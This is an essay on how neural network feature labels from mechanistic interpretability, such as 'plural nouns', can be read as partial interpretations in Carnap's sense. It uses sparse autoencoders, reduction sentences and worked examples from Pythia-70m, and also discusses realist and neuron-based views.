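# Feature labels in neural networks as partial interpretations tied to behaviour

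## What a feature is and how it gets its label

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next, one fragment at a time. Engineers design the training process, but nobody writes the rules that determine the trained network's output. Training produces these rules as part of an enormous set of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover these rules by breaking a network into pieces small enough to describe. Researchers call many of these pieces features and give each a short label in ordinary language, such as "plural nouns" or "deception". People who study or audit a model then reason with the labels, because nobody can reason with the raw numbers.

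Researchers and philosophers disagree about how much a feature's label tells us. The label could be a definition of the feature, or the name of something that exists in the network whether or not anyone describes it. A more modest view is that the label interprets the feature in part, through tested links to the network's input texts and its resulting behaviour. Choosing among these views requires some knowledge of what researchers measure and where the labels come from.

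### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model first splits its input into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rare words into pieces. For each token, the network holds a list of numbers called the activation vector, and each layer adds to the values in that list. Pythia-70m, a small open model designed to support interpretability research, has six layers and uses 512 numbers per token. A ten-token sentence therefore has 5,120 numbers at each layer, and none of them is labelled with a meaning.

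The simplest unit to study is a single position in the list, a neuron. Its activation is the number at that position. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each position. How far an activation vector points along a direction is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the weight for its position. With weights (0.6, 0.8) and an activation vector (2, 1), the sum is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. A neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Much of the early evidence for directions came from word vectors, lists of numbers that stand for single words. In an example cited in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as though one direction represented gender and another royalty.

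*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. No short label fits one, because the label would have to list the different things the neuron responds to.

Elhage and colleagues' explanation, which they call superposition, is that a network can store more features than it has neurons if each feature gets its own direction and the directions overlap slightly. In a space of n dimensions only n directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. The overlap makes one strongly active feature look like several others being weakly active, but this causes little error as long as the features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once.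 A toy network that had to fit five features into two dimensions stored more of them as they became sparser. When the features were active often, it stored only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in opposed pairs, and with still sparser features it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues still found them in networks trained so that superposition was impossible. A simple example is a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of text, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on for only one kind, the network predicts that kind's token perfectly and splits its prediction evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for two kinds, the network always splits its prediction between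 two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that responds to two unrelated kinds of text. Redesigning the network did not seem likely to solve the problem, and most researchers looked for better units inside existing networks, though *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) works with neurons directly.

### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

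If features are directions and nobody knows which ones, one can try to learn them from data. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that researchers train on the activation vectors of a larger one. Its task is to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to language models at about the same time as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. In the notation of *Towards Monosemanticity*:

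$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **x** is the activation vector, **b** is a fixed offset, **d**ᵢ is the direction of dictionary entry i, and fᵢ(**x**) is that entry's activation, the number that tells how strongly the entry is present. An encoder computes the activations in one step:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

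W_e is a table of learned weights, **b**_d and **b**_e are learned offsets, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. Training jointly minimises the squared error of the reconstruction and the sum of the activations multiplied by a penalty weight. This penalty makes most activations zero.

For example, suppose the activation vector is (1.2, 2.3, 0.8), with no offset, and the dictionary has five entries: the three single neurons (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and two mixed directions, (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The three single-neuron entries reproduce the vector exactly, with activations 1.2, 2.3 and 0.8, which sum to 4.3. Taking 2 of the first mixed direction and 1 of the second gives (1.2, 1.6, 0) + (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 2.2, 0.8), which is off by 0.1 in the second coordinate. The squared error is 0.01 and the activations sum to 3. The SAE's loss is the squared error plus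 the sum of the activations times a penalty weight λ. This is 4.3λ for the first description and 0.01 + 3λ for the second, so the two-entry description has the lower loss once λ exceeds about 0.008, despite its small error.

Real dictionaries are much bigger. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, and mostly analysed a dictionary of 4,096 entries. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and instead keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The reconstruction errors are not always small. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report a test that replaced GPT-4's activations with a 16-million-entry dictionary's reconstruction of them. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation. The labelled entries therefore describe an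 incomplete copy of the network's state.

Each entry has two sets of weights, one in the encoder and one in the dictionary. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as the pair. The encoder weights determine when the feature is active, and the dictionary weights determine what it then adds to the network's state. A single label may not describe both.

### From numbered entries to short phrases

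The entries in an SAE's dictionary are numbered but not named, so labelling one requires looking at the texts on which it is active. *DECODE* (2026), a study of how labelling goes wrong, gives two easy cases: a feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" gets a label about mathematics, and one active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" gets a label about typos. But dictionaries typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 entries, far too many for people to read through.

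The automated procedure goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which applied it to neurons. The researchers ran a model over a body of text, recorded one neuron's activation at every token, and picked out passages where the neuron was most active. They then gave the tokens and their activations to a second model, the explainer, and asked for a short account of what the neuron is active on (Atkinson and Feucht, *Automated Interpretability*, 2024). The explainer's answer became the label. OpenAI used GPT-4 as the explainer and published labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, but most of the labels scored poorly against the neurons' activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applied the approach to SAE features.

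The recipe has changed little since, and Liu and Deng (2026) still call it dominant. Studies differ mostly in which texts they give the explainer. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), GPT-5 receives the 15 model responses with the highest activations and looks for what they share. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the range of nonzero activations, and has two models write labels and test each other's. The choice of texts matters because a label based only on the top examples describes the feature at its strongest, while weaker activations, which may be far more common, can follow a different pattern.

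Either way, the label comes from the inputs that activate the feature, so it can miss what the feature does. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the company's summary of the 2023 work, gives a good example. A neuron active on full stops might help the model capitalise the next word, or it might count sentences. "Full stops" is a correct label in both cases. Some newer methods instead label a feature by computing which tokens it makes more likely. For one feature in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, Liu and Deng get "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". These tokens show what the feature promotes but not which texts activate it. Sharkey and colleagues recommend treating any such description as a hypothesis until someone has tested it, and complain that researchers have often skipped the testing.

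### The unit and what it stands for

A feature is part of the network, but a label such as "plural nouns" describes something in the text that the feature represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the two using terms from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle of a representation is the internal thing that does the representing, such as a neuron or a direction. The content is what it represents, such as a curve, a bridge or plural nouns. In Pythia-70m, the vehicle for plural nouns might be a column of 512 weights.

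Interpretability researchers use "feature" both for something inside a network and for the property it represents. An earlier essay by Williams, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects examples. In an influential 2020 paper, Olah and colleagues write that "Features are connected by weights", which can be true only of things inside a network. They also describe neurons for recognising "dog related features, including heads", which belong to the dog. Elhage and colleagues mostly place features in the input, but then call curve detectors a feature. The ambiguity matters when researchers interpret a claim such as "The model has a deception feature". This may mean that some direction is active on certain texts about deception, which is easy to check, or that the model represents deception, which is much harder to check. A researcher can be quite sure that the direction is active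 on those texts and still be wrong about what it represents.

Some researchers now call a dictionary entry a "latent" to avoid confusion over the word "feature". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list four things that interpretability papers call features (neurons, directions, dictionary entries and nodes in a circuit) and report that the word most often means a dictionary entry. All four are vehicles. It seems clearest to use "feature" for the vehicle and "label" for whatever people say about its content.

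Williams and colleagues ask what fixes a vehicle's content, such as what would make it stand for cats and not for dogs or cat-shaped things. The candidates they mention are its relations to inputs, outputs, training examples and other vehicles. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, take a behaviourist view. They treat prompts as stimuli and generated tokens as responses, and hold that a feature gets its meaning from the causal chains that run through it from prompts to generated tokens.

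Researchers also have not agreed on what makes a direction a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input, but that would include "cat plus car", which seems to be a mixture of two features rather than a feature itself. They also considered counting only properties that humans can understand, but that could exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding network may depend on and nobody has described yet. They ended up using "feature" to mean a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably have a dedicated neuron for. They concede that this definition is slightly circular, and they warn against settling on one too early. Three years later, Sharkey and colleagues still found no satisfying formal definition.

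All the definitions of a feature in *Toy Models of Superposition* concern properties of inputs. Joshi and colleagues instead define a feature as a subspace of the activation space (a direction is the one-dimensional case) and treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question. Their definition has a large advantage for judging labels. If a feature were by definition the property it detects, the label "plural nouns" could hardly be wrong about it, but a subspace can be identified without the label, so the label can turn out to be false.

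### The label "plural nouns"

The label "plural nouns" is a convenient test case because it is fairly clear which words count, and a model's choice between "is" and "are" shows whether plurality made a difference. Solinsky and Pakhomov gave Pythia-70m pairs of sentence openings that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, such as "man" or "men", and looked for features whose activations separated the two. They found several that run high on plural nouns and low on singular ones. These features respond most strongly to different kinds of plural noun, though someone who saw the top tokens for any one of them could reasonably label it "plural nouns". Feature 108 in the model's input layer is strongest on words for people, such as "men", "women" and "children". Feature 1173 is strongest on words for objects, such as "balloons", "lamps" and "trucks". Feature 365 leans towards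 art, learning and religion, with "songs", "museums" and "prophets" among its top words. The researchers also found more features that mark plural nouns than features that affect the verb when altered.

The wording of a label also matters, because similar descriptions can cover different words. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* describes one neuron by hand as "plural nouns across languages", while the automated label is about occurrences of the plural suffix. Both descriptions cover "dogs", but only the first covers "mice", which is plural without a plural suffix. The examples behind the description by hand include the Russian word *sinimi*, a plural form of "deep blue", which fits only the automated label because it is an adjective with a plural ending.

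A person who writes "plural nouns" beside a feature could mean different things by it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) distinguishes two. The label might mean that the feature is active on all plural nouns and on nothing else. A feature that is active on "children" but not on "lamps" would then not fit the label. Or it might mean that the feature is a cause through which plurality affects the model's output, so that changing the feature should change "are" to "is". A feature can pass either test and fail the other. The person may also have meant only that the feature tended to be active on plural nouns in the sampled texts. People usually attach the label without noting which meaning they intend.

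## How a term can be partly interpreted without being defined

A definition of a label gives a condition that holds exactly when the label is right. Many terms in chemistry and psychology have no such definition, and in the 1930s philosophers of science began to work out how these terms can still have a testable meaning. Much of this work came from Rudolf Carnap, a member of the Vienna Circle, which wanted to tie scientific statements to observation. In *Testability and Meaning*, Carnap (1936) argued that even "soluble" has no definition in terms of what people do and see, and proposed a looser kind of rule instead.

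### Why "soluble" has no definition

The obvious definition is that a thing is soluble in water if it dissolves whenever someone puts it in water. Write Q₁ for "x is in water at time t", Q₂ for "x dissolves at time t" and Q₃ for "x is soluble in water":

$$Q_3(x) \leftrightarrow \forall t\,[Q_1(x,t) \rightarrow Q_2(x,t)]$$

This definition fails for things that never touch water. In the logic Carnap used, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Carnap imagines a wooden match that he burnt completely yesterday. It was never in water and never will be, so Q₁ is false at every time and the part in brackets is true at every time. The definition therefore makes the match soluble, even though wood does not dissolve in water.

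The repair is to put the test condition first:

$$Q_1 \rightarrow (Q_3 \leftrightarrow Q_2)$$

If a thing is in water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. Carnap called this a bilateral reduction sentence, "bilateral" because a test can show either that the thing is soluble or that it is not. If a match burned up without ever being put in water, the sentence is true whether or not the match was soluble, so it doesn't determine which.

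The same problem arises with definitions of internal states. Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, discusses psychologists who defined "the rat expects food at L" to mean roughly that if the rat is hungry, has learned to run along a certain path, is now on that path and finds it blocked, and one of several other paths points straight to L, then the rat will take that one. Read literally, this means that every rat that has never been in the maze expects food at L. The definition could instead say that the rat *would* take the path, as a matter of causal necessity, but Hempel thought this idea was not clear enough to rely on.

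Unlike a definition, a reduction sentence for "soluble" does not let people replace the word with others wherever it occurs, because it leaves untested things undecided. Carnap considers deciding these cases by stipulation. One could stipulate that a thing is soluble only if it has been in water and dissolved (Q₃ ↔ Q₁ ∧ Q₂), or that everything is soluble unless it has been in water and failed to dissolve (Q₃ ↔ ¬Q₁ ∨ Q₂). Both fit every test result, but they conflict on everything untested. A chemist wants neither, since later research may show that some untested things are soluble and others are not. The chemist would then have to withdraw either definition, but could keep a reduction sentence and add to it.

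For example, chemists could add the law that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. The match was then insoluble, because other pieces of wood have failed to dissolve. Chemists discover such a law by testing some things, then decide to rely on it for things they haven't tested. Each new law shrinks what Carnap called the region of indeterminateness, but a substance that nobody has ever put in water remains inside it. A term is partially interpreted when it gets its meaning this way, from rules that tie it to observations under stated conditions rather than from an equivalent definition.

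Many terms have more than one rule. Physicists can measure an electric current by the heat in the wire, the swing of a magnetic needle, or the amount of silver separated from a solution or hydrogen from water, and Carnap would write a reduction sentence for each method. One such sentence alone is a convention about a new word, so no experiment can refute it. Two together imply a factual claim, such as that a needle swing of a certain size goes with a certain amount of silver per minute. That claim does not contain the word "current" and could be false.

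### Two links for a plural subject

Feature labels can be partly interpreted in the same way. A link is a rule that states what researchers should observe, and under which conditions, if a label is right. An input link connects the label to the texts on which the feature is active, and an output link connects the label to what the model does when the feature is active or someone changes it. The tested range of a link is the set of inputs, interventions and models on which researchers have checked it.

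Let Q₃ be the claim that a model treats the subject of a sentence as plural. Defining Q₃ in terms of verbs would fail in the same way as the definition of "soluble". Suppose Q₃ meant "if the next word must be a verb that shows number, such as 'is' or 'are', then the plural form is more likely". Then the model would count as treating the subject of "The dog will" as plural, because the next word there is one like "be", which doesn't show number, and an "if" statement counts as true when its condition isn't met. Two links can be used instead of a definition.

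- **Activation link.** If the text is one of the tested English sentences, then Q₃ holds if and only if the feature's activation is above a threshold: T → (Q₃ ↔ H).
- **Verb link.** If the next word must be a verb that shows number, then Q₃ holds if and only if the plural form is likelier than the singular: V → (Q₃ ↔ P).

Now take a text that meets both conditions. By the activation link, Q₃ and H are both true or both false. By the verb link, the same goes for Q₃ and P. So H and P must also agree:

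$$(T \wedge V) \rightarrow (H \leftrightarrow P)$$

The resulting claim no longer contains Q₃. It says that, in tested English sentences that call for a singular or plural verb, high activations go with plural verbs and low ones with singular verbs. A researcher can check this by counting, without taking a view on what it means for a model to treat something as plural.

It can also be false. The table gives six sentence openings with made-up activations and a threshold of 1.

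| Opening | Activation | Likelier verb | Does the model treat the subject as plural? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The dogs" | 3.2 | are | Yes, by both links |
| "The dog" | 0.1 | is | No, by both links |
| "The key to the cabinets" | 2.4 | is | Yes by the activation link, no by the verb link |
| "The dogs will" | 2.9 | same form for both | Yes, by the activation link only |
| "Los perros" (Spanish for "the dogs") | 0.3 | son ("are") | Yes, by the verb link only |
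| "Los perros van a" ("the dogs are going to") | 0.2 | same form for both | Neither link applies |

The opening about the key refutes the consequence. Perhaps the feature responds to any nearby plural noun, so "cabinets" is enough to activate it. Feature 108 in Pythia-70m is strongest on words for people. If its activation stays below the threshold on "The lamps" and the model still prefers "are", the consequence is false there too. Researchers could respond by restricting the activation link to sentences with a single noun, or by changing the label to "plural noun nearby". They could also raise the threshold to 2.5, which happens to fit all six rows.

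Carnap later separated the factual content of such links from the choice of a word, using a device from the philosopher Frank Ramsey that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Reconstruction of Scientific Theories* explains. The device replaces the theoretical term with a variable and claims only that some property X exists for which all the rules hold. Carnap took the resulting sentence to express the factual content of the theory, and treated the rest as a decision about how to use the word. For the two plural links, this Ramsey sentence is equivalent to the correlation. If H and P agree wherever both links apply, a suitable X always exists, because it can match H where the activation link applies, match P where only the verb link does, and be anything elsewhere. So a researcher who has checked these two links against each other has found a correlation between an activation and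 a verb form, and has chosen a phrase for it.

A label with only one link of this kind therefore cannot be wrong. If "the model treats the subject as plural" means nothing beyond a high activation on tested sentences, no result could count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the rule for "soluble" does have a little factual content by itself, because it implies that something that dissolves once will dissolve every time it is in water. The activation link gains no such content, since a fixed network always computes the same activation for the same text. By contrast, people can directly test a plain input claim such as "this feature is active on plural nouns", because they already know which nouns are plural.

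The last row of the table is in the region of indeterminateness. We can say that the model treats that subject as plural or that it doesn't, and either choice is consistent with the links. Ten such cases would allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 interpretations. These form an equivalence class, a set of interpretations that we cannot tell apart from the available evidence. Adding another law could shrink the class, for instance that a model treats a sentence and its translation alike. Extending an existing link instead risks a contradiction. In the "Los perros" row, the activation link would contradict the verb link if it covered Spanish. Whether a real label carries over to another language needs to be tested.

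Real links also have exceptions. Carnap allowed for this in 1956 with rules that hold only with a certain probability, such as 0.8, and thought them especially important in psychology. With exceptions, the derivation only limits how often the activation and the verb can disagree. Suppose each of the two links fails on at most 5% of the sentences that meet both conditions. At least one link fails whenever the activation and the verb disagree, so they can disagree on at most 10% of those sentences. If a researcher finds disagreement on 16%, then at least one link fails on 8% or more.

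No number of successful checks makes a label certain. Carnap thought that even "There is a white sheet of paper on this table" could never be certain, because it implies endlessly many predictions and we can test only some of them. At some point people decide they have enough evidence to accept the sentence. The observations limit that decision but do not fully determine it.

### From single rules to networks of laws

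Terms in physics are usually introduced as part of a whole theory. Lutz (2020), in *Two Constants in Carnap's View on Scientific Theories*, retells the standard history of how Carnap loosened his account to make room for this, though Lutz himself thinks the later view was there from the start. In 1928 Carnap held that observation terms could define every scientific concept, and in 1936 he turned to reduction sentences. By 1956 he described a theory as a set of formulas that gets its empirical meaning from correspondence rules, which connect some of its terms to observable things. One of his rules assigns the higher temperature to whichever of two bodies feels warmer. He did not require the body with the higher temperature to feel warmer, because people do not notice small differences in temperature. A term without a rule of its own gets its meaning through formulas that connect it to terms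 that have one.

Hempel illustrates such rules with a prediction about the moon and a coasting rocket. Rules of measurement convert instrument readings into masses, positions and velocities. Newton's laws then give later positions and velocities, and the rules of measurement, applied in reverse, give the readings an observer should expect. Hempel then raises a puzzle he calls the theoretician's dilemma. If theoretical terms connect observations with other observations, a law that connects the observations directly could replace them, and if they don't, they are unnecessary anyway.

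The same puzzle arises for labels. Why shouldn't researchers just record the correlation between activations and verbs, and drop the phrase "treats the subject as plural"? With two links and no plans for more, I think they would lose very little. The phrase becomes useful as links accumulate. Suppose researchers add an input link: in short sentences where the subject is next to the verb, Q₃ holds if and only if the subject is a plural noun. Where its conditions overlap with those of the other two links, there are now three correlations to check, and five links would give ten. The phrase stands for all of these correlations, and if any of them fails, that counts against the phrase.

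Psychologists arrived at a similar picture. They cannot observe reasoning ability directly, so they write tests for it and then have to argue that the tests measure it. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct such as reasoning ability gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a web of laws that connects it to other constructs and to things people can observe. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, applies this proposal to benchmarks that test language models for such abilities. Before writing a benchmark, researchers should write down which tasks make up reasoning and how it relates to other abilities. The scores should then correlate with scores for related abilities, such as working memory, but not with scores for unrelated ones, such as emotional intelligence. If a model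 does extremely well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, as some studies suggest models do, that is evidence that something is wrong with the tests or with the network.

Freiesleben prefers this account to two others. Denny Borsboom's causal account requires that the ability really exists in the model and causes the scores. Freiesleben considers this hard to defend for language models, partly because interpretability research has so far found mechanisms mostly for narrow things such as the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether people are justified in the conclusions they draw from a score, but Freiesleben objects that this gives little help in working out what "reasoning" means. Borsboom replies to Cronbach and Meehl that correlations are never enough, however large. Freiesleben grants that correlations do not establish a cause, but argues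 that a cause should produce them, so checking them is at least necessary.

A network for "plural subject" would be much smaller. The feature's activation should correlate with plural verbs and perhaps with later pronouns such as "they", and it should not depend on whether the sentence is about the past or the present. Such a dependence is easy to overlook when a label is based only on the texts with the highest activations.

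### Provisional labels and exact activations

Some interpretability researchers already treat labels as provisional. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) studied AI agents that must decide whether to answer directly or call an external tool, such as a search or a calculator. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from SAE features whether a step needed a tool. In the open model GPT-OSS 20B, the most predictive features included ones labelled "mathematical expressions, numbers" and "legal and formal language". A language model wrote these labels from top-activating examples, and Tatsat and Shater describe them as "brief interpretability anchors", not definitive names. They also warn that features may change with the model version and how the SAE was trained.

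Tatsat and Shater are similarly careful about output. When they set the ten highest-ranked features to zero, the probe changed its prediction on 4 of 10 steps, which connects the features to the probe. They did not run the model itself with the features removed, so they leave open whether the features affect its decision to call a tool. Linking these labels to the model's output would require that test.

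Applying Carnap's theory to feature labels in neural networks is an analogy, and it fails in one important respect. Carnap's examples were solubility and electric current, Freiesleben writes about benchmark scores, and Tatsat and Shater do not mention Carnap.

In physics, a quantity such as electric current is itself theoretical, because nobody can see it and the needle that measures it can stick. But anyone who has a network's state and the SAE's fixed weights can calculate a feature's activation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) describes a criterion from the philosopher Joseph Sneed that makes the difference precise. A term is theoretical relative to a theory if every method of finding out where it applies depends on some part of that theory being true. The activation is not theoretical in this sense, because reading it doesn't require assuming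 that the label "plural nouns" is right. The label's content is theoretical, because to find out whether the model treats a subject as plural, one has to rely on the activation link, the verb link or another link like them.

This means researchers can't blame a failed prediction on the measurement, as a physicist can when the needle doesn't match the silver. A researcher who gets 2.4 for "The key to the cabinets" will get 2.4 again on recomputing it, so the fault must lie in a link or in the label. Researchers still have to choose which number to compute. Tatsat and Shater average the network's state over the last 32 tokens before they apply the SAE, and a different window would give different but equally exact activations.

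### Three objections and their bearing on labels

Carnap's account lost most of its supporters. Lutz reports that Hempel himself had rejected correspondence rules by 1970, and many philosophers came to describe theories as sets of models instead. The critics had different complaints, some more relevant to feature labels than others.

**"Partial" has no clear meaning.** Hilary Putnam wrote in 1962 that, on Carnap's view, a partial meaning is drawn up to the theoretical terms "by osmosis" (quoted in Wüthrich, 2014, *Putnam looks at quantum mechanics (again and again)*). He and Peter Achinstein considered several more exact versions of the idea and rejected them all. Achinstein argued that the rules can give part of a term's meaning only if the term has a whole meaning, and Carnap denied that theoretical terms have one. Putnam considered the idea that the rules pick out a class of intended models.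 He objected that ruling out absurd models requires further terms, such as "physical magnitude", whose meaning science is still working out. He added that a theory with a false prediction would have no such model, and so would be meaningless when it should only be wrong.

Suppe (1989), in *What's Wrong with the Received View on the Structure of Scientific Theories?*, defends partial interpretation against both of them. He argues that the rules restrict which interpretations are permissible but need not rule out every interpretation that scientists would reject. A theory that makes a false prediction still describes a possible world, though not the actual one. This seems to me a good answer, and it is exact for the plural links, because we can count the interpretations that remain. The row about the key makes the links false of that model, but everyone can still understand them.

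The interpretations that the links leave open are a problem for labels. If every plural subject in the tested sentences ends in "s", the links fit "the subject ends in s" just as well as "the subject is plural". Readers will assume the second because the label contains the word "plural". Physicists could give "charge" a technical meaning, but labels consist of ordinary words that already have meanings. Suppe suggests, in reply to Achinstein, that the rules may capture part of a meaning that a term already has. This is probably true of labels, so readers will usually read more into a label than its links support. The excess is small for "plural nouns" and can be very large for "deception". Freiesleben has the same worry about "reasoning", which people tend to understand as they would if it described a person.

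**There is no sharp line between observation and theory.** If observation excludes instruments, then people who wear glasses do not observe what they see through them. Putnam noted that "satellite" is a theoretical word for something visible, while "angry" is an everyday word for something that is not. Suppe adds that people can smell some gases and can feel an electric charge from a socket. Carnap had conceded in 1936 that the line was not sharp and that he was drawing it for convenience. David Lewis later avoided the need for a general line by putting on the observation side the terms that people understood before the new theory was introduced.

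With that amendment, the objection barely applies to "plural nouns", since people understood activations, nouns and verbs before anyone wrote the label. "Deception" is harder because an output link for it might begin "if the model has the correct answer and gives a different one", and "has the correct answer" is another claim about the model's internal state that needs its own links. Carnap required such terms to form a chain, in which each rule uses only observable terms or terms introduced by earlier rules. He also distinguished confirmable terms, where people know what would count as evidence, from testable ones, where they also know how to set up the test. Many labels that matter for safety may be confirmable but not yet testable.

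Suppe's own objection is that correspondence rules mix meaning with measurement. When physicists test a law about falling bodies by dropping a milk bottle, they correct the measured speed for air resistance before comparing it with the law. Suppe wants to keep correcting the data separate from comparing it with the law, because the two steps go wrong in different ways. Carnap's correspondence rules combine instruments, corrections and borrowed theories in one rule and count that rule as part of the theory, so a badly calibrated instrument would be a reason to change the theory.

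This objection applies more directly to feature labels than the other two do. The activation link contains a threshold, a particular SAE, a choice of tokens and a list of sentences. If all of that is part of what "treats the subject as plural" means, then moving the threshold from 1 to 2.5 changes the meaning of the label, and two laboratories that get different results with different SAEs are not disagreeing. It is better to state separately how to obtain the reading and what the label claims about it.

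A failed prediction does not show whether the label or the measurement is at fault. Freiesleben describes the same problem for benchmarks, where the test, the theory, or both may be wrong. He recommends doubting the benchmark first, because researchers are still learning how to build good ones. I would hesitate to apply that advice to labels, because a threshold is so easy to adjust that a researcher who always doubts the measurement first could save almost any label. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the threshold and the conditions in advance, then checking the links on new sentences.

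## How much a label claims on realist, practical and causal readings

If labels are partial interpretations, a researcher who labels a feature "plural nouns" claims only the links between the feature and behaviour that have been tested. Many researchers mean more than that, and some mean less. Realists think a good label names a unit that the network really computes with. Pragmatists judge a label by what people can do with it. Some researchers doubt that human words fit a network's concepts at all, and others want every label restated as a claim about cause and effect.

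### The realist case and the readable neuron

Realists can compare feature labels to variable names in ordinary software. A compiled program is a long string of numbers, but its programmer wrote it with named variables, and a skilled engineer can often work out that a certain location holds the account balance. The name "balance" is correct because the program stores the balance there, whether or not anyone has checked.

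The boldest version of this idea for neural networks is the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that a network represents everything it computes with as directions in activation space, and that each direction stands for one thing people can understand on its own. If both claims are true, a long enough list of labelled features would describe the network completely, and people could check a model for safety by reading the list. The weaker claim that networks represent *some* properties as directions has plenty of evidence and few opponents.

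Realism offers a good explanation of why labels succeed. If a label predicts a feature's activations on new texts, and changing the feature changes the output as the label implies, the network probably uses the feature in the way the label describes. Otherwise, the label's success would be a coincidence repeated in every test.

SAE entries are an awkward basis for this argument because they come from a second network that researchers trained, whereas neurons belong to the network itself. Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons were readable units all along. Cammarata helped produce much of the evidence against that view, including OpenAI's 2023 labelling project, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure.

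The original example of superposition came from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no second published example. Almost no neuron in InceptionV1's last layer made sense, but when Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, with more recent architectural improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, but none that combined cars with something unrelated.

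Language models gave similar results. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job and 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% remain unexplained. The audits count the two ends of a neuron's range separately. Many apparent mixtures seem to arise because a neuron's job expands during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

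This is consistent with Bricken and colleagues' example of a single on-off neuron, where training favours a neuron that responds to two unrelated kinds of text. The four kinds in that example have nothing in common, so no pairing is better than another. If the same token followed two of the kinds, a neuron that was on for exactly those two would let the network predict their token perfectly, and the network would split its prediction between two tokens the rest of the time. The average loss would be ½ ln 2, about 0.35, compared with ln 2, about 0.69, if the neuron paired one of them with an unrelated kind. So training favours related pairs when kinds of text have similar continuations, and the neurons in a network that has too few of them can be broad without being arbitrary.

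Other work on language models supports using neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that neurons form as sparse a set of units as SAE entries. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, point out that a neuron's effect is simple, because the network multiplies the neuron's activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to its own state. They found that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods, but that they are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

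The main opposing result comes from a much older network, the 2012 image classifier AlexNet. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and found that the neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations. Cammarata blames early architectures for messy layers, so both findings could be right, but researchers would then have to establish readability separately for each kind of network.

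Readable neurons are good evidence for realism about the vehicle, meaning the unit itself, but weaker evidence for realism about its content. One of Cammarata's neurons is strongly active on the *Titanic* and weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. Some of its activations looked unrelated until Cammarata noticed that the next word was "boat". The labelling tool had missed this because it only used earlier text. People could label this neuron "the *Titanic*", "steamship voyages" or "'boat' comes next". Cammarata says that the 90% figure depends on how far one goes into the weak activations and on what counts as one thing. The neuron exists whichever label people choose, but the best label depends partly on a threshold that people set.

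### Objections to the strong feature hypothesis

The strong feature hypothesis could be false even if every neuron were readable, because a network may do things that no list of labelled features describes.

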